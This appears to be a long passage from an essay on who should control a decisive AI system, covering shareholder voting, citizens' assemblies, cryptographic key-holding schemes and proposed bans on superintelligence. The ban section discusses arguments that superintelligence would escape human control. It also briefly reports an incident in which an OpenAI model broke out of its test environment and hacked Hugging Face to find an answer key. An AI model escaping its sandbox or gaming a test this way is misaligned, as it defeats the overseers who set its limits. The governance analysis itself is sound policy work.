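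Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", or at least as something the status quo already approximates. He offers it for comparison with other plans rather than out of strong conviction, and he means it mainly for the years before full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink government altogether. A decisive system could arrive just as those years end, so the model only partly answers who should control one. Whoever controlled the company then would have the most influence over what came next.

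### What a share would buy

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, AGI Corp, with three classes of shares. All three earn profits, but Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B and Class C shares, and founders could receive some of Class C. Bostrom chose the numbers only as an illustration, and would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

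But numbers like these make it very easy to concentrate the votes. Suppose the founders hold one share in every thousand, as Class C, and everyone else holds Class A. The founders then cast 1,000 votes for every 999 the public casts, so they win every vote while owning 0.1% of the company.

Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares up to some high limit, perhaps 20% of the company for any one country. China could then own a fifth of AGI Corp. But if China held only Class A shares and the founders held one share in a thousand, China's stake would carry 10% of the votes. If the founders held one share in a hundred, it would carry less than 2%. The US government could reduce China's influence further because, as Bostrom notes, it can already cap foreign ownership of sensitive companies, or restrict foreign investors' voting rights and access to information.

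### Who controls the votes now

Several frontier developers already sell shares to the public, or are about to, without giving the public control. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta were publicly traded in June 2025, when Bostrom noted that a few people held the controlling stakes. Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Anthropic's filing for its move to the stock market in autumn 2026 describes five classes of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share and can never carry more than 49.9% of the total vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. It has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

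The Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Any four of the seven who agree can therefore decide almost any shareholder vote. The founders would keep this power even if they gave away 98% of their other shares, and it lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days. Another single share gives Anthropic's independent trust the power to elect most of the board. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally has no votes. According to Lichtenberg, the filing warns investors that the public's votes will usually not change the result.

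Anthropic planned the founders' extra votes to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. There is a good argument for this, because the company expects to burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), and impatient investors might have fought the six-week delay that Amodei announced in November. But the extra votes would also let the founders speed up over shareholders' objections.

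OpenAI is still private. Altman said in September that it would not rush to go public, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has since put off its share sale. Its restructuring in October 2025 gave a nonprofit foundation the power to appoint its directors, so selling shares would not by itself give the public control.

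Unequal voting rights are also becoming more common outside AI. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. This trend runs against Bostrom's model, which depends on companies spreading their votes.

### Is it fairer than American control?

Bostrom compares his model with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal say, 4.2% of the world's people would have a say and the other 95.8% would have none. When everyone inside a group has an equal share and everyone outside has nothing, the coefficient equals the fraction left outside, here about 0.96.

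The Gini coefficient for the world's wealth was about 0.89 in a 2022 data set. No standard database includes one for share ownership, but Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of the wealth but 54% of the publicly traded shares. On these figures, selling AGI to the world's investors spreads influence slightly more evenly than giving it to the American public.

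He thinks the real gap is wider, because governments would tax the companies' profits and spend the money on people who own no shares. Americans would also be unlikely to have an equal say in a secret national project. Even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, until Roosevelt died.

These points are fair, but the coefficient is a poor guide to who should hold the keys. India has about 17.8% of the world's people, so control by India alone would score about 0.82, much better than shares open to everyone. The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have just under a tenth of the world's people. If their citizens had equal influence, the coalition would score a little over 0.90, about the same as Bostrom's investors. Hardly anyone would choose between these groups by their scores, because the coefficient ignores who is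 left out and what the people in charge might do to them.

It also measures the wrong thing if votes do not follow shares. Suppose seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the public's votes are as concentrated as Bostrom thinks shares are. The coefficient for votes then rises to between 0.95 and 0.96, and the advantage over American control disappears. Even this figure understates the inequality, because whoever has 50.1% of the votes wins every time and the other 49.9% have no effect.

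Many shareholders would not cast their own votes. Three American asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many people. But savers cannot vote fund managers out, and they usually choose an index fund because it is cheap, not for how its managers vote. If the American government wanted to influence a shareholder vote, it could start with these three asset managers, which are subject to American law.

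Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that the realistic alternatives, an American project or a privately held company, would probably give them even less. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. That would be an improvement, but it would be expensive. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, 1% of the company would cost $12.5 billion, and 1% of the votes would rarely decide anything.

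### What property law protects

Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring shareholders to a new international body. Property law is well established, powerful people with money in the company would want to keep the peace, and governments and companies might accept the arrangement.

American history gives the legal argument some support. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 to work together on atomic energy, and in 1944 to continue after the war. Congress cut Britain off anyway in 1946. A shareholder has firmer protection than an ally, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and foreign owners can sue in American courts.

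But this protects the shareholders' money rather than their votes. The government may take the company if it pays a fair price, and the former owners would have cash but no say over what the AI does. In a war, foreigners might not even get the cash. After the United States entered the First World War, it seized the American subsidiary of the German company Bayer and auctioned it in 1918. A Chinese fund with a fifth of AGI Corp would be most at risk of losing its shares in a crisis between China and the United States, which is when the Chinese government would most want the fund's votes to count.

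Multinational companies that build in countries with unreliable courts sometimes take on prominent local families as partners, so that someone influential loses money if the government seizes the project. Bostrom similarly hopes that American and foreign elites with shares in AGI Corp would oppose its seizure. They probably would, but they would have the same reason to oppose a long pause or a safety rule that cut profits. Their opposition might also not be enough to prevent a seizure. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to nationalisation than arms manufacturers are, because they could make enormous profits, would employ few people for their size and might be blamed for mass unemployment.

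A government can also gain control without taking any shares. Under Bostrom's model, the host state could halt work on more advanced systems until they met its standards, and insist on vetting the staff. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon penalised it without taking any stock. A promise not to expropriate leaves these powers in place, and it should, because a state that gave them up could not stop a dangerous model. Bostrom calls the result a kind of dual veto, in which a project goes ahead only if both the company and its government want it to. Shareholders influence this 2-of-2 rule only through their votes on the company's board. Algon (2025) summarises the model and its critics in *Open Global Investment*, naming the host government and the heads of the laboratories as the parties in control, and investors among those who share the benefits.

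Feasibility is the most persuasive of the three reasons. Nobody has to negotiate a treaty, private investors provide the money, and Algon estimates that the model would take months to set up, compared with years for a project run by governments. However, companies have so far found it easy to sell a share of their profits but have been much less willing to sell control, which shareholders would need in order to hold a key.

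### Switching off a seized company

Bostrom's more direct protection for foreign shareholders is the scheme in which the American data centres keep running only while enough key-holding countries send signed messages. If M countries hold keys and at least N messages must arrive, M − N + 1 countries can halt the machines by withholding theirs. In one of his examples, no country can halt them alone, but any two-thirds of the countries can. With nine countries, six would have to stop sending, so N would be four.

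With these numbers, Washington would have to keep four of the nine governments on its side after a seizure, by persuasion or threats, and the other five could do nothing. Raising the minimum to seven messages would let any three countries stop the machines, which would defend better against seizure but make blackmail easier. Either minimum would work only if the United States could not remove the mechanism once it held the buildings. Bostrom also suggests putting some data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure would not capture everything.

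Governments would hold these keys, even though the scheme is meant to protect investors. A pension fund in Norway could ask its government to withhold a message but could not do so itself. A country with a large investment would lose money by using its key, because switched-off data centres earn nothing, whereas a country with few shares and a rival AI project might welcome the halt. The key holders should therefore be countries with a lot of money in the company and no comparable system of their own. That would exclude China, the foreign investor whose cooperation matters most.

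### Rivals with shares

Bostrom concedes that rival states might build their own systems even if they owned a good deal of the American company and trusted Washington to respect their property. The United States could still refuse, for military reasons, to sell them the most capable AI. China would receive dividends from a technology that its army and companies could not use. Bostrom says shares would not be enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

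He argues that an American government project or a privately held company would give rivals an even stronger reason to race. That is probably right, so open shareholding is a modest improvement on either. It could do more if everybody came to believe that racing was likely to end in catastrophe, because a country that stopped would still own part of the project that continued. But owning shares would do little to reassure a country that feared domination more than poverty.

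Some of Bostrom's critics doubt that investors could trust the arrangement. China limits foreign investment and tightly controls its companies, and even the United States may be unable to make a credible promise to investors. Algon reports Bostrom's reply that this makes the model less likely but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds suggests investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But investors who trust the government to repay its debts may not trust it to leave alone a company that might be worth more than the rest of the economy and might be able to defeat the country's army.

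### Can anyone buy a right to govern?

A more basic objection is that buying a share gives someone a claim on a company, but no right to rule people who had no part in the sale. This matters little while the company makes ordinary products, since customers can go elsewhere and governments can regulate it. But if the first AGI project turns into a world government, as Forethought fears, its shareholders would vote on how to govern everyone, and most of humanity would have no vote while some people had millions. Bostrom's argument does not depend on wealth justifying that kind of authority. He claims only that his model is better than the alternatives he thinks governments might accept.

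Wei Dai, a cryptographer, objects that the model rewards the wrong people. The founders and early investors of AI companies would become enormously rich and influential by doing something that, in Dai's view, made a catastrophe more likely. In Algon's summary, Bostrom replies that society does not currently tax people for increasing such risks and that it may be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the existing rules. Higher taxes would fit the model as long as they stayed well below 100%. This answers the complaint about money better than the one about power, because a founder who paid a very high tax on dividends could still keep shares carrying half the votes.

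Even a small stake might make its owner very rich if AI produced as much wealth as Bostrom thinks possible. He imagines somebody who owns a thousand galaxies giving away 0.1% of them, enough for ten solar systems per person. But a holder of 1% of the votes is as easy to outvote in a rich world as in a poor one.

Shareholders would also depend on courts to make the company count their votes and pay their dividends. A decisive system could by definition overrule those courts. The company's directors could then cancel the annual meeting, and shareholders could not hold them to its charter unless someone outside could still switch the system off.

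## Citizens: assemblies, votes and public key holders

Shareholders vote in proportion to their money, but keys could instead go to ordinary people whatever they own. The best argument for this is that ordinary people would have less to gain from releasing a decisive system. A president, general or chief executive who helps to release one may end up ruling with it, while a nurse or farmer chosen by lot has no official power to expand and goes home afterwards. In Denizen's podcast *Citizens Assemblies*, the democracy campaigner Claudia Chwalisz similarly argues that in ordinary politics, lobbyists have less to offer people chosen by lot, because they cannot seek re-election and need no campaign money.

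A lottery also makes it hard to bribe people in advance, because nobody knows who will be drawn. Suppose 30% of adults would back a seizure of power in return for a share of the proceeds. In an assembly of 100 people drawn at random, the chance that a majority would back it is roughly 1 in 100,000. If seven people drawn the same way held the keys and any three could use them, the chance that at least three would be willing is about 35%. The protection therefore depends on the size of the group as well as the lottery, and it lasts only until somebody finds out who the members are.

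Citizens of democracies already have governments to represent them, but they control those governments mainly by voting them out, and a government with a decisive system might not hold another election. Citizens may also lose their informal power. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a proposal for citizen juries to oversee AGI, starts from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's warning that once AI can do people's work, the powerful will have less reason to invest in people, much as some rulers with oil revenue can ignore their citizens. Strikes, for example, achieve little against an employer who no longer needs workers. Holding a key would give citizens back some of that leverage.

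### Referendums, lotteries and elections

A referendum suits a few founding decisions, such as what to align the system to, who may change that later and who holds the other keys. Voters can only accept or reject a text that somebody else has written. The process is also slow. An Irish citizens' assembly began work in October 2016 and voted on abortion in April 2017, and the referendum was held in May 2018. A worldwide vote would also need nearly 200 governments to allow an honest count. India and China would have over a third of the votes, as they would if countries' votes were weighted by population.

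Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing people by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, now doubts there is time to begin with a full global assembly. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) proposes starting with a consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each reach roughly a billion people a month. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then debate the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace it.

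An obvious weakness is that the companies would both own the systems and run the first count of public opinion. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and wants the UN to convene the last assembly so that the companies do not control the process. The constitution would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and diplomatic pressure. It would therefore give voters a key only if they could also block a system that violated it.

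A standing assembly chosen by lot can study a question and change a proposal before voting on it. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides an assembly's possible work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. In an emergency, officials should act, but within limits an assembly has set in advance.

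This seems right, so an assembly could hold a release key over alignment, deployment and the weights, but it should not be the only body able to halt a system. Members who already knew the subject might decide on a release in days, while new members would need weeks.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, to act as a witness that all sides in the AI race believe. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters eat well only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Companies and governments would likewise prefer a shared slowdown but will abandon it if they doubt the others, and evaluators hired by the laboratories cannot reassure a rival government. However, the assembly's members would depend on inspectors to tell them what was happening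 in the data centres, and the Chinese government would have to trust those inspectors too. Like the joint US-Chinese laboratory, the plan also offers little to a government that expects to win the race.

Elected world representatives could take every major decision, supervise the staff all year and leave urgent matters to a committee that could meet within hours. The European Parliament shows that voters in 27 countries can elect one chamber, but those countries share courts and laws. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, note that there are no global sanctions to stop countries from ignoring such a body's decisions. Elections under a dictatorship would mostly choose the dictator's delegates. Elected members would also have careers, parties and an interest in expanding their offices, which would remove much of the reason for turning to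 citizens.

### A hundred people and a climate summit

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, held in 2021, was the first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world. The organisers used NASA data on population density to pick 100 points, favouring more populated places. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a community organisation near each point knocked on doors and approached people in the street to build a pool of candidates. The organisers then chose 100 people from this pool who roughly matched the world's population by age, gender, education and views on climate change.

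Members of the Global Assembly met online for 68 hours over twelve weeks. They did most of their work in groups of four to six, with facilitators, note-takers and translators. They wrote a People's Declaration for the climate summit in Glasgow. The Global Assembly also let anyone run a local assembly with the same learning materials.

The declaration did not oblige any government to act. Conway-Lamb and colleagues report that early assessments found limited influence on climate governance, and argue that any future assembly needs much clearer links to decision-making institutions. An earlier exercise, World Wide Views, involved 10,000 people in 76 countries before the 2015 Paris summit, but each country held its own one-day debate.

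The Global Assembly is good evidence that a worldwide lottery can select an assembly and that people with little in common can agree on a text. It is weaker evidence that members chosen this way could hold keys securely, because governments could ignore the assembly, so nobody had much reason to bribe or threaten its members.

### What AI companies did with public advice

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, an online tool that finds statements on which different groups agree. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on some 1,100 statements. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. Landemore reports that the public's model gave less biased answers in some areas.

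The experiment suggests that ordinary people can supply usable principles for alignment, the most important decision a key would cover. But all the participants lived in one country, and Anthropic had not promised to use their principles in its products. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution, with advice from Claude and some outside experts but not from the public.

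OpenAI's leaders proposed in May 2023 that AI's limits be set democratically. To look for a way to do this, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported. The grants paid for research and gave the teams no say over OpenAI's models.

Meta has held larger discussions. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to debate harassment in its virtual-reality service, and Meta held two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Companies can now consult the public quickly, but no company in these trials gave people the power to overrule it.

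### Assemblies on AI since 2025

Recent assemblies chosen by lot have been small and local. In 2025, forty randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and made twenty proposals, including one for a federal AI office. EPFL, the Swiss technology institute that ran the project, presents them in *Citizen's Assembly on AI* as "a compass for policymakers". In April 2026, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia opened an assembly on how AI could help people live independently in old age, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*. Its members can make recommendations, but its subject has little to do with who should command a decisive system.

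The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates in Washington on 15 September 2026 for the one-day Pro-Human Assembly. Despite its name, it was not a citizens' assembly in the sense used here, because people who already campaign on an issue cannot stand in for the public. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, wanted executive action because Congress would take too long (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The meeting brought political opponents together, but their demands were not binding.

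Several groups want something more permanent. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a lasting successor to the 2021 assembly that would begin with climate change and could later take up AI. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make local assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its precise form open. None of these efforts has authority over an AI model yet.

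### The people who guard the internet's root key

Private individuals hold keys to one piece of global infrastructure. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Since 2010 its operators have signed the root zone, the top level of the system, so that computers can detect forged answers. Those signatures ultimately depend on one private key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies at sites in Virginia and California. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the key stays inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering.

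*Trusted Community Representatives*, published by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, lists 21 main representatives from 17 countries. Each of the two sites has seven cryptographic officers, and another seven representatives hold shares for recovering the key from a backup. Four of the 21 have served since 2010, and twelve more people are in reserve. Representatives come from the technical community and apply by sending a statement of interest. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve. The representatives are therefore independent experts rather than a random sample of the public.

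The officers attend a signing ceremony about four times a year. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA the public keys it will need for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). At the ceremony, staff open two safes. Each officer's smart card is kept in a deposit box that opens only with both the officer's key and a staff member's guard key, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*. Three of the seven cards activate the device that signs Verisign's keys. IANA tries to bring at least four officers in case one cannot complete the job, according to its *Key Ceremony Roles*. An auditor attends, and cameras record everything, according to *Root Zone KSK ceremony* by Filip (2023), one of the officers. The ceremony of 30 April 2026 signed keys for July to September, according to IANA's *Key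 Signing Ceremonies*.

This is a 3-of-7 release key at each site, so five officers would have to stay away to prevent a ceremony at one site, and ten of the fourteen to prevent it at both. Even then, the internet would keep working normally until the existing signatures ran out. An officer who sees something wrong can refuse to take part and say so publicly. But the officers do not decide which domain names exist, and they cannot use the root key without ICANN's staff, who control the buildings.

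The rules can also be relaxed in an emergency. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, several officers mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN and watched the ceremony by video. That was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but with a decisive AI system, a would-be dictator might arrange an emergency to put every key in the hands of the staff.

The ceremonies have worked for sixteen years partly because the officers have so little to decide. They follow a script, and a corrupt officer could gain almost nothing by departing from it. If seven people could release a decisive AI on their own judgement, intelligence services would want to control three of them. The key holders for such a system should therefore have equally little to decide. An assembly would make the decision, and the key holders would check that its vote was valid and that the model they unlocked was the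 one it had approved.

They could also hold a stop key like the one in Bostrom's scheme. But if they signed only every three months, as the officers do, a halt could take up to three months, far too slow for an AI that is out of control. Signing weekly would shorten the delay, but the key holders would have to live near the site, where the host state could easily find them.

### Secrets, persuasion and the agenda

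An assembly cannot judge a release well without knowing what the system can do, and some of that information would help a thief or a rival. Screening members for security would weaken the lottery, because whoever ran the checks could remove awkward people. It would be better to let a smaller group, drawn by lot from the members, inspect the secret evidence in a closed building and tell the others whether the public summary was honest. Some risk of leaks would remain, as it would with a council of ministers, who have advisers, most of whom report to an intelligence service.

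Persuasion by AI is a more serious difficulty. Whoever controls the system could use it to write briefings and find the argument that works best on each member. AI could also tilt the debate without anyone intending it. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and captured less of the world's moral diversity. The Carnegie Endowment warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well.

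Assembly members could meet in person and work without AI, but the experts advising them would probably have used it, so it could still mislead them. Presidents face the same danger and have less time to think. A hundred people who compare notes should be harder to flatter or frighten individually, but one misleading briefing could fool them all. The assembly should therefore hear from rival experts who have used different systems, and the AI should stay locked if members cannot agree.

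Organisers also influence an assembly, though less visibly. At the Global Assembly, ten people from the founding organisations set the strategy, and a committee of nine experts oversaw what members learned. English was the common language. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that the proceedings gave little visibility to real challenges to mainstream views, and that some members thought their task was to learn rather than deliberate. An assembly with a key would need to hire its own staff and call its own witnesses. One useful model is the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, has set the subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019.

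The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, and argues for studying enduring democratic publics instead, which shape how people act together over time. The objection matters here because an assembly that disbands has no party, union or body of voters to defend its decision. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three and weakened others. A key that works without the president's cooperation would solve this problem, but only if the president could not seize the machines that run the AI.

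### Members who can be threatened

An assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 17 Chinese members, and many others would come from countries that punish dissent. These members might vote as their governments wished even if nobody threatened them openly. If 34 members were in this position and a release needed 67 votes, their governments could together block any release but could not force one through.

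Secret ballots would help, as long as no government could watch its country's members vote from home. Bringing everyone to a neutral country would be safer, but governments could still pressure the families left behind. Even the researchers who studied the 2021 assembly identified interviewees only by region and withheld the interviewers' names, which would have revealed the members' countries.

Democracies would also have to protect their members, who would lack a head of government's bodyguards and might have children at a local school. The organisers could train a pool of 1,000 people and draw 100 of them on the morning of a vote. Someone who had already bribed or frightened half the pool would have about one chance in 4,000 of controlling at least 67 votes. But a pool of 1,000 is hard to keep secret, and if it is secret, the public cannot easily check that the draw was fair. Auditors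 from rival countries could check it without publishing the names.

Named key holders cannot hide in the same way, because public trust in them depends partly on knowing who they are. IANA publishes its representatives' names and countries. They are protected because a kidnapper who took one officer's key would still need two other officers, the staff and the building.

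## The case that nobody should hold such a system

Every option so far assumes that somebody will build a decisive system and that the key holders could control it. Some people think nobody could control a superintelligence and want governments to ban it. Others expect superintelligence to arrive but want many companies and countries to have comparable systems, so that none is decisive. Both proposals are meant to avoid choosing who commands a decisive system, but somebody would still have to enforce them, and choosing the enforcer raises many of the same questions.

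### A treaty against superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who co-authored the MAGIC plan and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that nobody should build superintelligence. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until a person uses it, a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any country's security forces. Nobody knows how to keep control of one, and even if a scientist found out how, a less careful company could still rush ahead.

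Countries in the treaty would prevent development at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried it elsewhere. Miotti thinks they could do this because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and because satellites can see large data centres. This may not last, since within a few years better algorithms and smaller hardware could make a project too small to detect. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) repeated the call in September, urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

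*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that any country that understood the danger would want to join the treaty and help enforce it. It points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against an enemy, and Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. These are poor comparisons, because North Korea did build the bomb, in defiance of international law. Prohibitionists themselves believe that building a superintelligence would already be the catastrophe, so a ban has to stop countries from building one, which the nuclear treaties failed to do with North Korea's bomb.

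### Aguirre's control inversion

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gives the most developed argument that keys to a superintelligence would be worthless. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A stop key is supposed to let its holders shut the system down, and a release key over alignment is supposed to let its holders change the goals. Both keys are useful only if the holders understand what they are voting on.

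Aguirre's next premise is that control is adversarial. Whoever restrains a superintelligence is in a contest with something faster, more capable and better at strategy, and will eventually lose, whatever the initial restraints. This assumes that the system's goals include something its overseers would forbid, and there would be much less of a contest if its goals matched theirs.

He therefore adds the premise, meant to hold even if alignment is perfect, that people and a superintelligence differ too much in speed, complexity and depth of thought for control to be meaningful. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) explains that the well-meaning staff find ways around an executive who is hardly ever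 available, until the company runs itself.

A committee of governments would be even slower. At the same ratio, the thirty days that MIRI's draft treaty allows for confirming an emergency order would be about four years for the system. But the analogy is a stronger argument against day-to-day supervision than against a veto on a few large decisions. A loyal company could wait for its slow chief executive to approve a sale of the company. The harder problem is that the chief executive would rely on a briefing the company wrote. Key holders could keep their veto real by refusing everything they did not understand, but that might leave the system idle most of the time.

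The remaining premises concern the conditions under which companies are building AI. Competition pushes developers to take risks and hand more decisions to their systems. These systems may also learn to spread by themselves. Aguirre expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. That would leave little time to develop better methods of control.

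He concludes that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it. The first builder of a superintelligence would hold it only briefly, if at all, and would have decided only who released it. If five governments shared the release keys, they would only be deciding together when to lose control of it.

Some evidence already supports the premise about control. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Developers evidently cannot always enforce limits on systems far weaker than a superintelligence, but this does not show that control is impossible. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable in small steps, might in theory stay under control,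 though this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

The argument also has a gap, because a system might be decisive without being vastly cleverer than people. Millions of copies of an AI as good as the best human experts, running factories and an army, might be able to overrule every government while still obeying whoever commanded them. It would then matter a great deal who that was. Aguirre (2025) recognises this danger in *Keep the Future Human*, warning that a handful of companies could use superhuman AI to disempower most of humanity, and that many of the risks remain even if alignment succeeds.

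### Who enforces a ban, and who lifts it

In *Chapter 8* of the same essay, Aguirre (2025) says governments would have to stop companies, and also stop each other through agreements. Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. A "governor", as he calls it, could license a small amount of computation at a time, and a model would stop running when the governor withheld the next licence. The governor could also control which chips may connect to each other and limit a model's speed, which would reduce the chief executive's problem.

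This governor holds a stop key, the power to shut AI systems down. If each country had its own governor, a government that wanted to cheat could license itself. A single governor for the whole world could shut down everybody's AI, so hospitals and armies would depend on its goodwill. The MIRI draft starts with a council of the United States and China. Miotti leaves enforcement to the treaty's members but doesn't say how they would decide that someone had broken it. That could be difficult, because a company would probably describe a forbidden system as a powerful but permitted one.

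A ban also needs someone who can end it. In autumn 2025 a group of scientists and public figures, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support. Aguirre writes that people may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, but that humanity as a whole should make that decision deliberately. Neither text describes how humanity would do so. Whoever judges whether the conditions for lifting the ban are met would control whether superintelligence may be built.

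Deciding whether to lift a ban on such a system should involve more countries than enforcing it. The countries that make chips and run large data centres can enforce a ban with little help from the rest, but lifting it would affect everyone, including people in countries that have no data centres. The countries best able to enforce the ban are also the most likely to profit from ending it, so it would be unwise to let them make that decision alone.

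### Plan A

Some people who share these fears still prefer a controlled slowdown, because they doubt that a ban would last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He expects that if governments used a pause only to wait, it would eventually collapse and the race would resume.

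He has in mind the slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and its authors put the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even under the plan, but that every alternative is worse. In a discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project called a complete halt a serious proposal that "might even be better".

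The plan has four principles. Governments would forbid rapid intelligence explosions. Developers would publish nearly all their research except the model weights. Companies and countries that are behind would get time to catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. Axios' *First look* quotes the plan's aim as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

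In practice, the United States and China would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to registered data centres that both can inspect. They would set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They would then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

### Who can stop whom

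Plan A has no world regulator, so each government supervises its own companies. Companies can study each other's methods and warn about dangers, but they cannot halt a rival. If Washington objects to something a Chinese company is doing, it has to persuade Beijing to intervene.

In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Under the plan, a practice is banned everywhere once "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe, but there are no agreed weights and there is no count.

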